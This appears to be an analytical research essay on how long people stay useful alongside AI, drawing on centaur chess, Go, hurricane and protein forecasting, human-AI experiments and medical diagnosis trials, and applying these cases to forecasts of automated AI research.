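AI Impacts has measured a different quantity, the time machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. It estimates about 49 years for chess, from a 1957 program rated around 800 to Rybka in 2006. Grace estimates more than 30 years for Go. Three other AI Impacts reports in the series cover checkers (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), a strategy video game (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), and sorting photographs into categories (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

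| Task | Time to cross the human range | Complementarity period |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | About 10 years live, 14 by correspondence |
| Checkers | About 38 years | At most 13 years |
| Go | More than 30 years | Under 1 year |
| StarCraft | About 21 years | Unknown |
| Sorting photographs | 3 years | Unknown |

The table gives little evidence that machines that take longer to climb from beginner to champion also take longer to get so far past the champion that nobody can help them. Go programs took decades to cross the human range, but the complementarity period was then over within a year. The crossing may have been as slow in Go as in chess. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs had reached beginner level by 1987, but nobody knows when they first did. If the first program already played like a beginner, the crossing took 49 years, as it did in chess.

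The crossing time reflects the machine's average rate of improvement over decades, while the length of the complementarity period depends on how fast the machine is improving at the end. In Go, those two rates were very different.

### The pace of improvement, and the effort behind it

The pace of improvement fits the cases best of the four explanations that follow. AI Impacts gives the best chess engine a rating of 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year. Live chess teams lost their lead 8 to 11 years after 2006, when engines had improved by about 375 to 515 points at that pace.

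AlphaGo gained about 1,700 rating points in 15 months. If a person stops being useful once the machine has improved by about 450 points, people should have remained useful in Go for around four months, which is consistent with the little evidence there is. But chess and Go have separate rating systems, and nobody knows whether the same gain in points makes a human partner equally useless in both.

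In hurricane forecasting and protein structure prediction, machines improved slowly for years and then jumped ahead. DeepMind's hurricane model made roughly a decade of progress in one step, and AlphaFold 2 made a similar jump. In both fields, the period when people remained useful would have looked stable until shortly before it ended, so a field's past rate of improvement is a poor guide to when people will stop being useful there.

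How fast a machine improves depends partly on how much effort goes into it. Gwern argues that the chess period would have been shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued after Deep Blue. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, partly supports this. AI Impacts puts its 2017 rating at just under 3500, close to the 3529 that the best engine on the Swedish list had reached by 2019. A company that had been working on Go was thus able to match what chess programmers had built up over decades. However, AlphaZero relied on neural networks and computing power that were not available in 1998, so more effort then might have ended the period only a few years sooner.

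Gwern also thinks the period would have been shorter if the centaur tournaments had kept running. More tournaments would have shown more precisely when the teams lost their lead, but would not have changed when that happened.

### Uneven skill

A person can help a much stronger machine for longer if the machine still does some parts of the task badly. The best neural-network backgammon programs once had this kind of weakness. According to *the neural net backgammon programs*, they were world-class players, excellent at strategy but less skilled in "technical" positions, which people solve by calculating probabilities. A human partner could easily have recognised such positions and taken over.

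Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used simulated chess teams to measure how much a weaker player could add. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with Leela, which learned only from games against itself. Both programs played without searching ahead. The team played Stockfish from 500 openings, once with each colour. If Maia and Leela chose different moves, a "manager" program picked one of the two; otherwise the team played the move they agreed on.

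In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

| Who chose when they disagreed | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Always Leela | 35.2% |
| Always Maia | 40.0% |
| A strong engine, judging the two moves | 47.8–50.1% |
| A network trained on the team's own results | 54.4% |
| A near-perfect manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 79.9% |

The team was better than either member even when an ordinary engine chose between their moves. Making that engine stronger barely helped. With a deep search, it would have scored 94% playing its own moves, but the team never scored much above 50% when it made the choices. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect it picked moves that only a strong player could follow up. The trained network did better, although it was given only the position and not the two suggested moves. It had learned which kinds of position suited which player.

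The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions while Maia stayed the same, and made Stockfish stronger to match. Both realistic managers still improved on Leela after the first upgrade, but neither did once Leela was further ahead. The near-perfect manager continued to gain a lot from Maia's moves, although it rarely chose them.

In these experiments, the weaker player still offered good moves long after any realistic manager had lost the ability to identify them. But the near-perfect manager makes the weaker player look more useful than it was, because that manager could predict Stockfish's replies exactly. It could choose a poor move that happened to work against Stockfish, which no human partner could do. Leela was also not allowed to search, so it was far weaker than the engines that centaurs used.

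Uneven skill probably lengthened the hurricane period, since forecasters had to combine models that were good at different things. It may also explain why expert groups still had a small lead on RNA in 2024 but none on single protein chains. It explains less about Go, because KataGo's weakness against ring attacks hardly matters in ordinary games.

### Whether people can tell when the machine is wrong

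Overriding an AI helps only if people choose the right cases, and most experiments suggest that they are bad at this. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). The losses came when the AI was the stronger partner. When people were stronger, the combination did better than either alone (g = +0.46).

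Taken at face value, these averages imply that people stop improving the result of a typical laboratory task as soon as the AI overtakes them, so the task has no complementarity period.

Chess players and forecasters stayed useful for much longer, plausibly because they got years of feedback. A centaur found out after every game whether an override had worked, and the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasters every season. Participants in an experiment usually work with the AI for only about an hour and have never used it before. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

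In the 2024 analysis, neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The type of task mattered more. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero (g = +0.19).

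Dividing the work may help, because then nobody has to judge the AI's answer case by case. In more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few for a clear result. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, had more data. In it, combinations with some division of labour did better relative to the stronger partner (p = 0.031). They call this result exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

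Conversation could also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* compares people who could talk with a chatbot to people who only saw an AI's advice and its explanation. Those who only saw advice gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right. They captured just 21–38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whom to believe. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people who worked alone.

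The people who could talk with GPT-4o went from a wrong answer to a right one on about 29% of the questions, and from right to wrong on about 9%. People who were better at judging what the AI could do also benefited more from using it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. Krakowski and colleagues found something similar in centaur chess, where a player's rating in ordinary chess had almost no effect on results. But GPT-4o answered only 71% of the questions correctly by itself, so people had many mistakes to correct.

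Two trials on medical diagnosis tested what happens when the AI is far ahead of doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, and the others had only conventional resources such as reference works. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases and the scoring with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

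| | 2024 trial (medians) | 2026 trial (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 82% if the doctor went first, 85% if the AI did |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

In the 2024 trial, doctors with GPT-4 could have raised their median score by 16 points by copying its answers. In the 2026 trial, doctors got most of the gain that copying the AI would have given them. The AI alone performed about as well in both trials, so the improvement probably came from how the doctors worked with it. In 2026, the AI alone still scored higher than doctors using it, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.20). The doctors may not have lowered the AI's score, but there is no sign that they raised it.

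The order of work also affected the AI. When the doctor went first, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases that Everett and colleagues sampled, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore more likely to make the same mistake as the doctor, which makes it less useful as an independent check.

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which findings to record. Doctors might add more in those steps. The 2024 result for AI alone also comes from only three runs, using instructions the researchers had refined beforehand. Still, if diagnosing written cases counted as its own field, its period would be close to zero.

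Experience may not fix this. Epocrates, a medical information service, reports in a 2026 research summary that the people with the most expertise are the most reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice. It adds that regular use of AI may erode the skills needed to supervise it. If so, a doctor's overrides could become less accurate as the AI improves.

### How close results are to a ceiling

A person has nothing left to add when the machine already plays almost perfectly, and checkers is the clearest case. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer, so the two were roughly equal that year. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team "weakly solved" the game, meaning they found a way to play from the starting position that guarantees at least a draw. A program that follows their solution cannot lose, so a person can no longer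 help it avoid losing. By that measure, the period in checkers lasted at most 13 years. A person might still have helped to set problems for weaker opponents, since the solution does not cover how to beat them.

Two-player limit poker has come nearly as close to a ceiling. Researchers have computed a strategy so close to perfect that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show that it can be beaten.

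Of the cases where people are no longer useful, correspondence chess and the prediction of single protein chains were the most affected by a ceiling on performance. People may have stopped helping there partly because the programs no longer made mistakes that mattered.

Go and hurricane track forecasting show that the period in which people are useful can end before a program reaches the best possible performance. Go programs still had a lot of room to improve when people stopped being able to help, as AlphaGo Zero's later gains demonstrated, and DeepMind's track forecasts still have sizeable errors. The people available could not improve either program, although a perfect partner could have improved both a great deal.

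## Whether the lengths carry over to AI research

The finished periods in chess, Go, protein structure prediction and hurricane forecasting had a median length of 14 years, by the working figures. Two forecasts for AI research imply a period of less than two years. These forecasts could be right even if the past lengths are accurate, because research depends on people in a different way and AI may improve much faster than chess engines did.

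### Cotra's thresholds

In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures how much a field depends on people by how much output it would lose if they all stopped working. In every major industry, the loss has always been 100%. Farm machinery multiplies harvests, but there would be no harvest without people to operate it.

Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units of research. Each of Cotra's thresholds then depends on how much AI would produce alone:

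| Threshold | What AI would produce alone | Cotra's estimate for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | More than 0 | Within a couple of years, possibly already reached |
| Parity | More than people would produce without AI | Another couple of years later |
| Supremacy | More than 100 | Within a year of parity |

For research as a whole, the complementarity period starts at parity, when AI alone begins to outproduce people alone. By the removal test, it ends at supremacy. Cotra's estimates therefore imply a period of at most a year, about as short as in Go. People would stay useful for longer than that counting from today, but mostly before parity.

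When Cotra made these estimates in early 2026, she thought that without people, agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wasn't sure. Adequacy is hard to observe because no company would hand over its research to AI that could only just do it.

Cotra expects the gap between parity and supremacy to be short because AI companies would by then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. The extra researchers would speed up AI progress so much that people would soon hinder the work. This estimate depends on AI accelerating its own improvement, which did not happen in chess.

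Redwood Research's post from the same spring gives Cotra's median date for research parity as early 2030 and its author's as early 2031. If parity comes before 2035, the author's median estimate is that it would take about another 1.75 years to develop AI that a company would rather hire than the top human expert in any important research field. People would probably have little left to add by then.

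The author's median dates for these two events are 3.5 years apart, twice the median gap. The two figures can differ because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and a delay in either would push back the second event. Subtracting one median date from the other therefore overstates how long people would typically remain useful in between.

### When a small share of the work sets the pace

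A chess engine can finish a game alone, so a human partner can only make its moves a little better. In research, a person may do a step that AI cannot do at all, and the project has to wait for them. Suppose people do a share s of the original work and AI does the rest k times as fast as before. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Even if AI does its part instantly, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, where s is the share of the original time taken by the rest of the work. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

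| People's share of the original work | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose people on a research project only decide which results to follow up, and those decisions used to take 5% of the time. If AI does everything else 100 times as fast, the decisions take up 84% of the time that remains, so they largely determine how long the project takes. Hiring more people would allow more projects to run at once, but it would not shorten any of them. In chess, by contrast, a person who slightly improved 5% of an engine's moves might need hundreds of games to show that they had helped at all.

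The speed-ups measured so far put only a loose upper limit on the share of the work that only people can do. If AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and we treat the whole company as a single project, that share is at most 1/1.7, or 59%.

While such a step exists, AI alone produces nothing, so it has not reached adequacy and the complementarity period has not begun. The 1/s limit is therefore a reason to expect people to matter for a long time before that period starts, but not to expect the period itself to be long.

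It may even make the period shorter. In the 5% example, the team works at 16.8 times the original speed. Once AI can make the decisions too, it could work without people at 100 times the original speed. AI alone would then produce more value as long as its projects were worth more than about 17% as much as the team's. People could be far better at choosing what to follow up and still reduce the total value produced, because the rest of the work has to wait for them. Freestyle chess players had a mild version of this problem when they lost time on the clock operating their programs.

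### Reasons to expect a longer period

Unlike chess, research has no agreed score. AI companies have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America, this training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures of AI ability had sped up since 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

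The Redwood Research post estimated the size of this difference in March 2026. On software tasks that AI could check cheaply and that needed no new ideas, its time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On such tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes. The post suggested that AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. Most research at AI companies needs either such judgment or expensive checks.

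However, people also learn less when there is no score. Unlike a chess player, who soon sees the result of a game, a researcher who rejects an AI's proposed experiment may never learn what it would have shown, and could be wrong to overrule the AI without knowing it. AI may also make up for poor judgment with speed. The Redwood author believes that much progress comes from fairly routine research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would speed it up considerably. In the author's own safety projects, agents often made up for poor choices by doing the work far more thoroughly than necessary.

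Experiments that are slow and need a lot of computing power are therefore important. If a test takes a month and a large part of a company's computing power, AI cannot make up for a bad choice by trying every option. To use that time and computing power better than the top experts, it would need judgment at least as good as theirs, which the Redwood author thought was at least several years away.

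In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider two limits of this kind. A fixed amount of computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. They reply that with better algorithms, both experiments and training need less computing power. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) adds that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without hitting a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck, but that one could still appear later.

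Slow experiments also delay AI and people equally. They make the complementarity period longer only if people are better at choosing the experiments.

Research also involves many kinds of task. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that as AI takes over some of them, the job shifts to whatever AI cannot yet do. He also thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time.

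In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a robot may do 99% of a job and still need a person for the rest. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Lee also points out that chip factory workers know a great deal that isn't in any textbook.

These arguments are weaker for AI research than for mines or factories. Most of Lee's examples involve someone who has to be in a particular place, whereas AI researchers work mostly on computers. AI companies are also real organisations where AI can learn from daily use, and Cotra worries that they will develop very capable systems this way before the rest of the world notices. She replies to Lee that companies will train AI on unwritten knowledge where that is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out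 the rest by trial and error. A job can keep shifting towards new tasks only while people learn those tasks faster than AI does.

People may also keep deciding what is worth doing. In another Planned Obsolescence post, from January 2026, Cotra defined near-full automation as the point where firing all of the leading AI company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She imagined that people at that stage would still give teams of thousands of agents broad goals, such as developing algorithms that learn from less data.

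Setting such goals takes little time, though. If it made up 0.1% of the original work, it would limit the speed-up to 1,000 times, which is hardly a constraint. Setting goals also differs from predicting which idea will work, so AI could become better than people at those predictions while people still decided what the research was for.

### Reasons to expect a shorter period

AI already helps to design its successors, unlike the engines that ended the live chess period. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. Better software would let companies run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more effort.

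In a simple model, which effect wins depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far. If software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same hardware, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and progress keeps speeding up. When r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer than the last, and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown.

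The main weakness of this argument is that the full feedback loop needs AI to do all the work. Until then, the steps that only people can do limit the speed-up to 1/s. Davidson also thought such an explosion only moderately more likely after METR's November report. He mentions a shortage of computing power, and adds that some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs, so software might improve much more slowly on fixed hardware.

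AI research also gets far more investment than computer chess did. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have a combined annual revenue of about $30.5 billion, based on December 2025, according to the January post for Planned Obsolescence. If Gwern is right that more research after Deep Blue would have shortened the period in which people remained useful in chess, spending on this scale should shorten that period in AI research.

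But some gains from extra spending happen only once. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, when METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

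Finally, one general system can improve at many tasks together. Cotra points out in her conversation with Lee that programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised programs. Coding, conversation and essay writing became possible at around the same time, because developers trained models on a very broad range of text. If AI also improves at many research tasks at once, people who lose one kind of work to it may have little else to move to.

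The improvement could still be uneven. The Redwood Research author thinks good judgment in one field does not yet carry over well to others. AlphaFold had a similar limit. It solved most single protein chains in 2020, but experts still had a small lead on RNA four years later. Cotra and Narayanan agree that it would be useful evidence if training on games or simulations made AI much better at messy real-world tasks. Narayanan would count that against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress.

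The arguments for a long period and those for a short one may both be right, because they mostly apply to different times. AI's poor judgment and the steps that only people can do delay when AI alone can outdo people. After that, people no longer limit how fast AI can help improve itself, so the remaining progress could be quick. In that case, people would stay essential for several more years, but the complementarity period would be brief.

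### Years or AI progress

AlphaGo gained as many rating points in about four months as chess engines did in the decade before live teams lost their lead. If people stop being useful once machines have improved by a certain amount, the number of years this took in one field applies to another only if machines improve at the same pace in both.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, allows for changes in pace by estimating how long people without AI's help would take to get from one level of AI to the next, then dividing by how much AI speeds up the research. Suppose AI research had ten years of progress to cover, as live chess did, measured at the pace of people working without AI. A constant speed-up of 2 would cut that to five years, and a speed-up that rose smoothly from 2 to 20 as progress was made would cut it to about two.

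Nobody knows whether ten is the right number for AI research, since chess ratings do not translate into research ability. Time horizons at least measure AI's progress on related work. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Suppose people stop being useful when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year. The number of doublings is:

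log₂(2,000/27) = 6.2

If the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a year in about 22 months, by autumn 2028. This assumes that 27 hours is the right starting point, that the pace stays constant, that METR's tasks resemble research, and that people have nothing to add once AI completes half of all year-long tasks.

The target could be much too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra points out that longer projects are usually easier to split up. A team can divide a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks, but it can't divide an hour of debugging. In the extreme case, AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months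 (about 330 hours).

The table varies the target and the doubling time. METR estimated the doubling time at seven months before it revised its method and tasks in early 2026.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 330 hours | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

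With the starting point fixed, the results range from six months to more than three and a half years. But OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of the in-house tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the starting point could be three hours instead of 27, which would add another 11 months at the faster pace. The pace may also be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

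This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because there is no evidence that people stop being useful at any of these targets. The Redwood Research author estimated that, on software tasks that AI can easily check, the horizon had reached between a month and several years by March 2026. AI may therefore already have passed the 2,000-hour target on those tasks, but the author still expected large benefits from a little human advice each day.

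Even forecasts of the horizon have been unstable. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to the January forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so we can't use that figure to tell which forecast was better.

### People kept by rule or preference

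A company might employ people in research long after they stop improving the results. For example, a law could require a person to approve each large training run, or customers could prefer a company whose staff are accountable for its decisions. These jobs would not extend the complementarity period, which depends only on whether people make the work better.

A rule that requires approvals can still slow research down. If approvals made up 2% of the original work and AI couldn't speed them up, research could never become more than 50 times faster, however capable AI became. Slowing research might be the purpose of the rule, since it gives people time to notice problems.

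Cotra doesn't expect AI companies to keep people for long out of habit. In a third post for Planned Obsolescence, also from January 2026, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical limits will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and they face fewer rules than hospitals or law firms. Her view is a guess about companies' incentives, which a government could change if it wanted people to stay in charge.

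People can also keep their titles after losing their influence, so an organisation chart would not show whether they were still contributing. Cotra suggests to Narayanan that company heads might one day be in charge only on paper, because a company that did not let AI make its decisions would lose to competitors that did. Narayanan expects this too, but gradually, over decades.

The override formula is a better check. A company could record how often reviewers change an AI's decision and, where possible, test both versions to see whether the changes help. But someone who prevents one disaster in ten thousand decisions could look useless in a sample of a few hundred, so a poor score would not by itself justify removing the reviewer.

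The check is least useful for decisions about goals. An AI may predict better than any researcher which project will succeed, but whether that success is worth having depends partly on what people want. If the score counts only progress on benchmarks, as Cotra's 25% test does, people who choose a safer or more useful project over a faster one will appear to lower the score.
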